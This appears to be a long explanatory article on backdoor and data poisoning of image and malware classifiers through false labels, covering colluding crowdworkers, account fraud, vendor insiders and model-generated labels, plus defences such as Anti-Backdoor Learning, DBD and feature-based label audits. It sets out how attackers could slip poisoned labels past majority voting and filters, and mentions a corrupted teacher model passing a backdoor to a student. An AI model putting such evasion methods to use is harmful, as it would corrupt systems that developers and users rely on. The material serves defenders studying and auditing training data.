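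Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, annotators can mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but every picture of a leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. A poisoner breaks this assumption by mislabelling exactly the pictures that carry the trigger.

Cross-validation may also fail to expose a backdoor. If 75 stamped trucks labelled "deer" are split evenly across five parts, the model tested on any 15 of them has trained on about 60 others. That could be enough to teach it the trigger, and it would then predict "deer" for the 15 as well, matching their false labels. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by training a classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean. They used it to rank 50,000 training pictures, 100 of them poisoned, by how well each fitted its label. The 300 worst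 fits included about 20 poisoned pictures, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. They inspected the 300 themselves, knowing what the poison looked like.

### Honest mistakes in ten benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and had crowdworkers check the labels it flagged (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021).

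| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
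| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged labels, and Northcutt and colleagues extrapolated from it to all the flagged labels. The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't flag. Most of the figures describe test sets, and error rates may be higher or lower in the training sets, where poison would be.

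Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example alongside clear examples of both candidate classes. They could choose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

These workers evidently looked at the pictures, although Liu and colleagues got nearly random answers from the same platform a year later. Five people clicking at random among four answers would uphold the given label only about 10% of the time, but the workers upheld 85 of 100 flagged labels in MNIST and 221 of 275 in CIFAR-10. In 20news they upheld only 11 of 93, which is close to the random rate, so the numbers alone can't rule out careless answers there.

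"Error" is a broad term in this audit. For 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on the model's alternative label. For 597, they saw both the originally labeled object and the model's alternative, so the original label was incomplete but not false. For the rest, they saw neither or couldn't agree. Workers agreed on a replacement label for only 18 of CIFAR-10's 54 errors.

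Northcutt and colleagues released corrected versions of the test sets. They warn that a corrected label is occasionally wrong even when all five workers agreed on it.

### A random sample of 1,960 pictures

Someone who buys a dataset can rarely afford to check all of it. Suppose that a set of $N$ examples contains $K$ poisoned ones and the buyer checks $n$ at random. The chance that the sample contains no poison is approximately

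$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

If 75 of 50,000 pictures are mislabelled poisons, a sample of about 1,960 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample size needed varies greatly with the number of false labels. The four numbers in the table come from earlier experiments in which attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded.

| False labels among 50,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
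| 25 | about 5,650 |
| 50 | about 2,900 |
| 75 | about 1,960 |
| 1,000 | about 150 |

A buyer who is worried about only one class can check fewer pictures. If the 75 poisons are all labeled "deer", checking about 200 of the 5,075 pictures with that label gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one. This might suit a face-recognition system in which one label unlocks a door.

Reviewers can miss a poisoned picture even when it is in the sample. If they miss 10.8% of stamped and mislabelled pictures, as in the *Meta-Sift* test, the chance of catching at least one drops to about 93%, and the buyer needs to sample about 2,200 pictures to restore it to 95%. If there are 75 clean-label poisons and reviewers miss at least 86% of those they see, the sample of 1,960 gives at most a one-in-three chance of flagging any. The same reviewers would also flag about 180 clean pictures, so a single correct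 flag would be easy to dismiss.

### Three poisons among ten mistakes

On average, the sample of 1,960 would contain about three mislabelled poisons. At an error rate of 0.5%, close to the audited figure for CIFAR-10, it would also contain about ten accidental labelling errors, compared with about 114 at ImageNet's rate. At the lower rate, a buyer who only counted wrong labels would find about 13 instead of the expected ten and would not consider the difference suspicious.

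However, all three poisons are labelled "deer" and have the same patch. Honest mistakes are scattered or fall between classes that people confuse. For example, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that ImageNet has 645 missiles labelled "projectile". An annotator is unlikely to label even one truck "deer" by mistake.

The shared label is weaker evidence of poisoning than it seems. If ten honest mistakes fall at random across ten classes, there is about a 60% chance that at least three carry the same label. The repeated patch is much harder to explain as an accident, so a reviewer should group the wrongly labelled pictures by label and compare them side by side for anything that recurs. The sample must contain at least two poisons for this to work. A sample of 1,960 pictures does about 80% of the time, and raising that to 95% requires about 3,100.

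An attacker can make the comparison harder by choosing classes that people already confuse, such as cats and dogs. The label-only attack that Dey and Islam reproduced works on that pair and adds no trigger to the training pictures. But it used 1,500 false labels, so a sample of 1,960 pictures would contain about 59 of them, enough for the number of errors alone to stand out against CIFAR-10's usual error rate.

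The label-only attack by Xu and colleagues would be harder to find this way. It succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 50 false labels, and the sample would contain about two of them. The mislabelled pictures would be unaltered and might share only an ordinary feature, such as a background colour.

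## Who controls labels in practice

In the label-only experiments, the researchers could change any label, but few people who work on real datasets can. A crowdworker usually gives one of the several answers collected for each item, whereas an employee of the labelling company may be able to edit any line in the finished file.

| Who | Labels they can set | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker | Their own answers | Other workers' answers, hidden test questions |
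| Someone with many accounts | The answers from all those accounts | Workers outside the group, identity checks |
| Vendor staff who handle the final file | Any label in the file | The vendor's own controls, comparison with the original answers |
| Owner of a labelling model | Any label the model produces | Comparison with labels from elsewhere |
| Dataset curator | Any label, and which examples stay in the set | Whatever the buyer checks |

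### Five per cent of the crowd

Developers who use crowdworkers often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) credits Snow and others with showing in 2008 that combined answers from non-experts could match expert quality on language tasks. Majority voting corrects honest mistakes and also limits collusion.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the workers collude, that each item goes to three workers at random, and that honest workers are always right. The colluders decide the label when they hold at least two of the three places, which happens with probability

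$$3c^2(1-c)+c^3$$

If 5% of workers collude, this comes to 0.725%, or about 362 of 50,000 items, but which items those are is random. If the attack needs false labels on 1,000 particular pictures, the colluders will succeed on only about seven of them. The table shows how many of the 1,000 they would mislabel with other numbers of workers.

| Share of workers colluding | One worker per item | Three workers | Five workers |
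|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 40% | 400 | 352 | 317 |

The colluders also leave evidence when they are outvoted. If 5% of workers collude, about 135 of the 1,000 pictures would have exactly one colluder among their three workers. If all the colluders labeled trucks as "deer", a developer who kept the individual answers would find the same few workers making the same odd mistake. To avoid this, the colluders could compare assignments first and lie only about pictures assigned to at least two of them.

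Most of the protection comes from the random assignment. If the platform lets workers pick their own items, two colluders can both label each of the 1,000 pictures and win every vote. That takes 2,000 answers out of 150,000, or 1.3%.

Assuming that honest workers are always right also makes three-way voting look safer than it is when people often confuse the classes. If honest workers call a dog a cat 10% of the time, the votes will mislabel about 28 of 1,000 dogs with no attack. If 5% of workers collude, the number rises to about 57. The colluders have added 29 false labels, rather than the seven they would add if honest workers were always right, and each one looks like an ordinary mistake.

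### Weighing workers by their record

A simple majority gives a careless worker the same say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy in 1979. In their model, each worker $m$ has a table of error rates called a confusion matrix, in which $A_m(j,k)$ is the probability that the worker answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in class $k$ and $y_m$ is the worker's answer, then

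$$\Pr(\text{truth}=k \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m A_m(y_m,k)$$

The matrices are unknown at the start, so the developer can take the majority answers as a first guess at the labels, estimate each worker's matrix from them, use the matrices to improve the guess, and repeat until the labels stop changing. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains how this exposes spammers, who answer without looking. A spammer's answers don't depend on the truth, so all the columns of the spammer's matrix are the same.

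Karger, Oh and Shah later analysed yes-or-no tasks in which worker $j$ is right with probability $p_j$. They measured the quality of a crowd by

$$q=\text{average of }(2p_j-1)^2$$

and showed that the number of answers needed per item grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{q}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. Someone who guesses adds nothing to $q$. Someone who is always wrong adds as much as someone who is always right, because the method can learn to reverse their answers, provided the crowd as a whole is right more often than not. When poor workers become too numerous, accuracy falls steeply instead of gradually, a result that *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) attributes to Karger and others.

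Unlike either of these workers, a person planting a backdoor can label almost every picture honestly and lie only about those the backdoor depends on, which gives them an excellent record.

Giving each worker a single reliability score could backfire. In an example with 50,000 pictures, half of trucks and half of deer, three randomly chosen workers label each picture. Honest workers are right 90% of the time, or 9 to 1, so two who agree on "truck" count for 81 to 1. Colluders label everything correctly except 500 chosen trucks, which they call deer. Because they are right 99% of the time, the system would count each colluder's answer at 99 to 1, and one colluder would outvote two honest workers. If 5% of workers colluded, they would get about 71 of the 500 trucks labeled as deer. Under a simple majority they would get about 16, because a lone colluder would succeed only when an honest worker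 made a mistake.

Dawid and Skene's full matrix does better because all the lies are about trucks. The colluder calls 2% of trucks deer, so their "deer" label counts for only 50 to 1, and the two honest workers outweigh it. To win, the colluder would have to mislabel only about 300 trucks. More accurate honest workers also help. Two who are each right 95% of the time count for 361 to 1 together.

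The formula also multiplies the workers' probabilities together, which is valid only if the workers make mistakes independently. Colluding workers don't, so *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* calls them a particularly challenging case. Some newer methods treat colluders as outliers and try to filter them out.

Simulations don't always test colluders who are hard to detect. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), the simulated colluders answer every task and always agree with one another, which is far more conspicuous than lying about 1% of items. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a less conspicuous attack, in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones while shifting the combined answers on items the attacker has chosen.

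### One operator, forty accounts

One person with enough accounts could make up the 5% in the voting example. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on annotation platforms, including Outlier, which belongs to the data-labelling company Scale AI. People in countries with low pay rates rent or buy accounts registered in Europe or North America, and hide their location by routing their connection through a home there. One seller claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another man, who said he managed a team in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

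Nobody has verified these claims, and AlgorithmWatch doubted the second man's claimed job title. But 40 accounts would be 5% of a project with 800 workers. They would be negligible across Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. A small specialist project is therefore easier for colluders to capture than a large general one.

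Some statistical evidence of linked accounts also comes from a short survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), which had 49 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 50 from Prolific, a rival marketplace. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination, according to the paper. On Prolific, none did. If one person controlled that 40.8% share of a labelling project, they would win about 36% of majority votes among three annotators. But the sample was small and consisted of survey respondents, so the 40.8% figure can't be used as an estimate for annotation work.

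Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates flagged accounts. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four EU countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and face video. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud. If regulators restrict identity checks, vendors will have to rely more on random assignment and on comparing answers.

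### Careless workers and a saboteur

Researchers often call workers "malicious" when the workers only want to be paid for less effort. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which eight Mechanical Turk workers labelled each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the expected 0.7975. Several prolific workers were answering at random or by a fixed rule without reading the posts. The researchers removed every worker who agreed with the majority less than a quarter of the time and had the affected posts labelled again. Agreement then rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

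All of these workers had approval rates of at least 98%. According to the paper, people who post tasks hesitate to reject bad work because workers can retaliate on review sites. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of honesty. The test that did work would not catch a colluder who deliberately mislabels one picture in a hundred.

Reporting on large vendors mostly describes the same motive. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI's work for Google. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot output between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said 800 spammers once joined a single team. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached customers.

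Pay schemes can encourage haste. A researcher who interviewed Outlier workers told Reuters about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times. Even working all 24 hours, a person would have only about seven minutes per task.

Undisclosed use of chatbots is now a large part of the problem. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that companies had dismissed workers for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter. The companies' reviewers look for repetitive wording and unusually fast work. They are told that AI-detection software is unreliable and that they must not use it, whereas supervisors on the Google project were advised to use it.

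Cox also found a clear case of sabotage, though it rests on one anonymous account. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies said that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response and sometimes chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people also rate responses. The aim was to make the models worse in general, whereas a backdoor would require a trigger and consistent false choices on the examples that contain it, as in the experiments with preference annotators.

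Nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoor planted through annotation. The experiments by Jha and colleagues start from labels that are already false and don't test whether colluding workers could get them past a real platform. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a developer who found a few hundred wrong labels would probably blame careless workers. Fraud is still probably much more common than backdoors, because a spammer gets paid the same week, while a backdoor is useful only to someone who knows which model will use the labels and can later give it a triggered input.

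### Labels from a model

Some developers now have a good reason to replace crowdworkers with a language model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares text labels assigned by language models, 165 US crowdworkers and other human annotators. The models agreed with the other human annotators about as closely as those annotators agreed with one another, and more closely than the crowdworkers did.

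Such a switch would improve ordinary accuracy, but a single party would then set every label. Asking the same model three times doesn't restore the protection of a vote, because the model can give the same falsified answer each time. The model's owner, or anyone who can alter it, is in the same position as the attacker in Jha and colleagues' work, where a corrupted teacher model passed a backdoor to a student model through its labels alone. A developer can restore independent votes by using models from different companies. Dey and Islam suggest checking each label against features from a public image model that has never seen any of the labels.

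A developer who pays for human labels may receive labels produced by a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged 83.7% of its Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model, compared with 8% on Prolific. If annotators copied answers from the same chatbot at the Mechanical Turk rate, the chatbot would decide about 93% of majority votes among three annotators. Clicking on a label is quicker than writing a survey answer, so annotators may have less reason to use a chatbot. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, measures such as disabling copy and paste reduce the practice but don't end it.

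### After the vote

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who edits the file after the voting. That person can change all 1,000 labels they want to change, however many honest workers voted on each picture. They can also see the whole dataset, and a label-only attacker with a fixed trigger largely depends on being able to do so.

Outsiders may also gain control of labels by breaking into a vendor's systems. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* covers a 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI and Anthropic. The intruders used a weakness linked to LiteLLM, an open-source project. The reports concern stolen data and don't mention altered labels, but an intruder who can write to a vendor's storage can change labels just as its staff can.

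TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI kept contractor records in public Google Docs, including spreadsheets that marked people as "high quality" or "cheating". Contractors said that anyone with the link could edit some of the documents. The article doesn't report that Scale AI used these lists to decide whose answers counted. If a vendor used such a list to weight votes, someone could influence the labels indirectly by editing it.

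A buyer can make late editing harder by asking for every worker's answer as well as the final label, then recounting the votes. An insider who also falsifies the individual answers would pass the recount, so the buyer should send a random sample to a second vendor who can't see the first vendor's labels.

### What each pipeline leaves open

The same attacker can have quite different powers depending on how a developer assembles the data. The table covers five common arrangements.

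| Pipeline | Remaining attacker | Checks that restrict inputs | Checks that restrict labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped images, labelled in-house | Anyone who posts pictures, without label control | Limits on pictures per website, removal of near-duplicates, blurring | Labelling after download, logged access to the label file |
| Fully outsourced annotation | Vendor staff, and workers on their own items | Developer supplies the pictures and keeps the originals | Random assignment, recounted votes, a second vendor for a sample |
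| Malware labelled by antivirus engines | Anyone who submits files | Limits per submitter, grouping of near-identical files | Agreement among several engines, a second scan weeks later |
| Pairs submitted by users | Any user, with control of both fields | Limits per account, a delay before new accounts count | Relabelling by someone who can't see the user's label |
| Web image lists | Whoever now controls a listed address | Stored copies, or file fingerprints | Checking labels again after download |

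In-house labelling of scraped images gives the attacker the least power, provided staff assign the labels themselves. If the scraper takes the label from a caption or search term and staff only confirm it, the person who posted the image chooses both the image and its label. Staff should still reject a truck photo stamped with a trigger and captioned "deer", but a busy reviewer is more likely to accept a wrong label that has been suggested than to come up with it independently.

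When annotation is outsourced, how much an annotator can tamper with depends largely on who holds the pictures. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that Outlier contractors said they both gathered and tagged material from social media. Such a contractor has full control of their own examples. A developer who supplies the pictures can, with almost no effort, take back only a list of picture numbers and labels, and attach the labels to its own untouched copies. Anyone at the vendor who wants to poison the data can then change only the labels. Label-only attackers needed far more poisoned examples than dirty-label attackers when both had to use a given trigger.

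Poisoning attacks on security data predate those on images. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first attacks to the automatic detection of computer worms in 2006 and of spam in 2008, and later ones to malware classifiers. Because antivirus engines assign the labels, the obvious attack on a malware classifier is a clean-label one, in which the attacker hides a trigger in harmless programs and later puts it in malware.

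That attacker can also get false labels by trial and error. If the engines miss one new malware variant in twenty, someone who tests 500 variants will find about 25 that pass as harmless and can submit only those. The training set then contains malware labelled "harmless", the same kind of pair that an insider would create. Requiring several engines to agree makes this harder, though less so if the engines copy one another's verdicts. A second scan some weeks later may help more, because the engines will have had time to be updated.

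When users submit both an input and its label, such as a photograph of a plant and the plant's name, any user can carry out a small-scale dirty-label attack. The developer's main protection is to limit how much each person can contribute, but an attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts. Having a second person relabel the inputs removes the user's control over labels, but only if that person doesn't see the original label.

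Web image lists are the easiest to misjudge because the pictures at the listed addresses can change even if the labels are excellent and the list never changes. This happened in the earlier example, where a stamped truck replaced a deer.

The list's publisher can help downloaders detect replaced pictures by recording a hash of each original, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. The downloader computes the hash again and discards pictures that don't match. This also discards many harmless pictures, since websites resize and recompress their images, and a developer who is short of data may be tempted to turn the check off. The publisher must also compute the hashes when the labels are assigned. If the publisher computes them later, after someone has replaced a picture, the poisoned file will match.

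## Tests of label cleaning and loss-based filtering

A developer who can't verify who supplied the data can still search the training set for poison. Many automatic filters rank examples by their loss, which is high when a model's prediction doesn't match the label. Researchers who work on label noise usually discard the examples with the highest loss, while several backdoor defences target those with the lowest. Both approaches can work, because the same poisoned image can have a very high loss under one model and almost none under another.

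### One picture, two losses

A poisoned image might show a truck with the trigger and be labelled "deer". A model that has never seen the trigger might give "deer" a probability $p$ of 0.01, which makes the usual loss, $-\ln p$, equal to 4.6. A model that has learned the trigger might give it 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. If ordinary deer pictures have a loss of around 0.4 at that point in training, the poisoned truck ranks far above them by loss with the first model and far below them with the second.

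Label-noise methods rely on networks tending to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a high loss early in training is a reasonable sign of a mistake. Co-teaching, a well-known example, trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. This suits honest mistakes, which have little in common. Pictures with a trigger share that trigger, and a network can learn it at least as quickly as it learns a class.

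The table gives the loss one would expect for four kinds of poisoned example.

| Training example | Under a model that never saw the poison | Under a model that has learned the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped truck, labelled "deer" | High | Low |
| Stamped deer, labelled "deer" | Usually low | Low |
| Stamped deer, distorted to be hard to recognise | Probably high | Low |
| Untouched truck, labelled "deer" by a label-only attacker | High | Often still high |

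The untouched truck is an exception because it doesn't show the trigger, so learning the trigger helps the model less in fitting the false label. A developer therefore needs to know what the scoring model was trained on before deciding whether to distrust the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples.

### Screening with 1,024 trusted pictures

The screening test by Turner and colleagues at MIT, mentioned earlier, used the most favorable conditions for high-loss filtering, because the scoring model had trained on 1,024 trusted pictures and no poisoned ones. Even so, the 300 highest-loss pictures out of 50,000 included only about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones.

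Deleting those 20 would probably not have disabled the backdoor, since the same attack needs only about 75 and 80 would remain. The screening is more useful as a warning, because someone who sees 20 mislabeled pictures with the same patch in the corner can search the remaining pictures for that patch.

About 280 of the 300 flagged pictures were false alarms, presumably because a classifier trained on so few small pictures misclassifies many ordinary ones. A better scoring model should rank more of the poisoned pictures near the top, but it would have to be one that hasn't been trained on the suspect labels.

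### Pictures that a network learns too quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues look at the low-loss end of the ranking. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine different attacks, with 10% of the data poisoned, and compared the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures. The loss on the poisoned pictures fell faster under all nine attacks. For six of them, including the label-consistent one, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The poisoned loss fell more slowly for the clean-label stripes and for two attacks that work on a network's internal features.

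In *DLP*, Ying and Wu (2023) measured training accuracy and found the same order. Early in training, networks were more accurate on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, both for the BadNets patch with false labels and for the stripes with correct labels.

The 10% rate probably makes this difference larger than a developer should expect. A clean-label attacker who only alters existing CIFAR-10 pictures must poison the entire target class to reach 10%, and a pattern that appears on every deer is unusually easy to learn. Li and colleagues also found that the poison's loss drops faster at higher poisoning rates. Turner and colleagues found a less consistent difference with only 300 poisoned pictures.

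Li and colleagues cite an older study with a conflicting result, in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training. They attribute this to the study covering only simple BadNets attacks. That explanation isn't convincing, because the BadNets patch was among the attacks their own networks learned within two passes.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-loss pictures after a few passes through the training data didn't work as a defense. The loss curves show only averages. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss and so aren't deleted, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures to work. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 passes many clean pictures have a low loss too.

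Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, widens the difference before it makes the cut. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the loss $\ell$ on each example with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell, \qquad \gamma=0.5$$

While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign of the gradient flips and training raises it again. The loss on clean pictures stays near this threshold, where the model gives the right class a probability of about 61%. The loss on poisoned pictures tends to fall so fast that it drops past the threshold.

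The method then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. In the remaining passes, it lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on that 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. This can work even if the 1% includes only a small fraction of the poisoned pictures, because all of them link the same trigger to the same class.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Labels | Success without the defence | Success with it |
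|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | False | 100% | 3.04% |
| Blend | False | 100% | 16.23% |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each picture) | False | 100% | 18.46% |
| Stripes | Correct | 99.46% | 0.09% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 99.83% | 0% |

Across the ten attacks in the main test, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The defence did better on the two clean-label attacks than on most of the dirty-label ones, which is possible because it does not check whether labels are wrong.

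Some of the improvement may not come from the filter. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without random crops and flips, because these weaken the triggers, but trained the defended networks with them. Turner and colleagues found that crops and flips alone made a trigger patch in one corner essentially useless. A fairer comparison would have used the same training routine for both.

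The method also assumes that the isolated share is much smaller than the poisoned share. If an attack used 25 poisoned pictures and the method isolated 1% of CIFAR-10, it would isolate 500 pictures, at least 475 of them clean, and then train the model to misclassify all 500.

Raising the loss on suspected poison may work better than deleting it. In a separate test with the BadNets patch, Li and colleagues removed the 20% of pictures with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch on the rest. The attack still succeeded 11.21% of the time, compared with 3.04% for the full method.

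### From a loss ranking to the trigger's own features

A single loss threshold also treats all classes alike, although some are harder to learn than others. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) therefore uses loss only to choose its starting sets, taking the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss as suspected poison and the 20% with the highest loss as presumably clean.

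They then look inside the network for features that respond far more strongly to the suspected pictures. For each feature, they compute

$$d=\max_{\text{suspected}} f-(\mu+3\sigma)$$

where $f$ is the feature's value for a picture, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the presumably clean pictures. They add up the values of the features with the largest $d$ and split the whole dataset into two groups by that total. The group that looks clean joins the presumably clean pictures, and the process repeats for eight rounds.

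On CIFAR-10, this method caught 99.95% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean pictures. If that average covers all nine attacks in the paper, two of which are clean-label, the method caught at least about 99.5% of the poison in each. That is excellent, but the dirty-label attacks used poisoning rates of around 5%. If the attacker used only 25 pictures, a starting set of 500 suspects would again be mostly clean.

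The presumably clean set also has a weakness, because Chen and colleagues take it from the high-loss examples, where label-noise methods look for wrong labels. It would probably include honest mistakes and label-only poison, which the method would then use as its standard for normal data. Ying and Wu similarly trust the labels of the pictures that the model classifies with the least confidence, reasoning that a model is usually confident about poison.

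### Training that delays the use of labels

A developer can also try to stop the network from learning the trigger. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called DBD, which trains most of the network without labels until late in training.

DBD begins with self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture without using any labels. The network gives a stamped truck features similar to those of other trucks, since it doesn't use the "deer" label. The heavy cropping and recolouring in this step also damage the trigger. Next, DBD freezes these features and trains only the final layers, using all the labels. It then keeps the labels for the half of the pictures with the lowest loss and removes the labels from the rest. Finally, it trains the whole network on both the labelled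 and unlabelled pictures.

This selects low-loss examples, as the label-noise methods do, and it works because the features are learned without labels. Huang and colleagues checked this by running the later steps on features from ordinary supervised training. The label-consistent attack in the table poisoned 1,250 pictures, or 25% of the target class.

| Training method | BadNets patch: success | Label-consistent: success | Label-consistent: clean accuracy |
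|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.19% | 94.82% |
| DBD with features learned from the labels | 100% | 98.50% | 90.70% |
| Label-free features, no filtering | 5.20% | 5.87% | 82.08% |
| Full DBD | 0.96% | 0.34% | 91.45% |

The filter gave almost no protection against either attack with features from supervised training. Both attacks mostly failed with label-free features, even without the filter.

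The filter did little to stop label-consistent poison. A correctly labelled deer lies near other deer in the label-free features, so many of the 1,250 poisoned pictures probably passed the filter and kept their labels. The attack failed because the features held too little trace of the trigger for the final layers to use. The later steps mainly recovered about nine points of clean accuracy.

DBD still lowers accuracy somewhat. Against a version of the label-consistent attack with a smaller distortion, it cut the attack's success rate from 99.33% to 0.01%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.90% to 89.67%. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised a trigger to survive self-supervised learning and could change every pixel. That attack succeeded 99.70% of the time without DBD and 1.02% of the time with it.

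### The same neighbour test on four sets of features

Dey and Islam measured how much a filter's results depend on the source of its features. They used FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images, with 1,500 false labels among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. They kept the labels and the test the same and changed only the model that supplied the features.

Their simplest test compares each picture's label with those of its 20 nearest neighbours:

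$$d=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with a different label}}{20}$$

A truck labelled "deer" should score close to 1 if the features place it among other trucks. The reported AUROC measures how well the scores rank false labels above correct ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

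Dey and Islam also used a prototype test, in which they averaged the features of each class and checked whether a picture fit another class's average better than its own. In the strongest version, they recomputed each average without the 20% of pictures farthest from it, since false labels can distort the average.

The frozen features came from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels. The table also gives AUPRC, which depends more than the first score on how many of the top-ranked examples really have false labels. With 3% of the labels false, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.03. Where a cell has two values, the first is for trucks relabelled mostly as deer and the second is for dogs relabelled mostly as cats.

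| Source of the features | Neighbour test: AUROC, dogs | Neighbour test: AUPRC | Prototype test: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's network, trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| Frozen DINOv2, small version | 0.967 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| Frozen DINOv2, larger version | – | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| Same network as the victim's, trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

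The last row is only a control, because a developer with correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that supervised features can reveal wrong labels very well. They become worse at it when the network trains on the false labels and moves the features of the mislabelled dogs towards those of the cats.

Dey and Islam also ranked the pictures by the poisoned network's loss, treating the highest loss as the most suspicious. The AUROC was 0.893 for trucks and 0.757 for dogs, so these false labels still tended to have a higher loss than correct ones after training. A defence that isolates low-loss pictures would therefore tend to miss them. But to catch 90% of the false labels on dogs, a high-loss filter would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled pictures, about 60% of the clean data. The prototype test on DINOv2 features would delete 2,082.

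### What SPECTRE deletes

FLIP's designers recommend SPECTRE as a defence. It takes internal features from a network trained on the suspect data, estimates how they normally vary within each class using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and removes the pictures that stand out. Dey and Islam had it delete 20% of every class, while the prototype audit deleted about 6% of the whole set. They then retrained the victim model on what was left.

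| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Success on the source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
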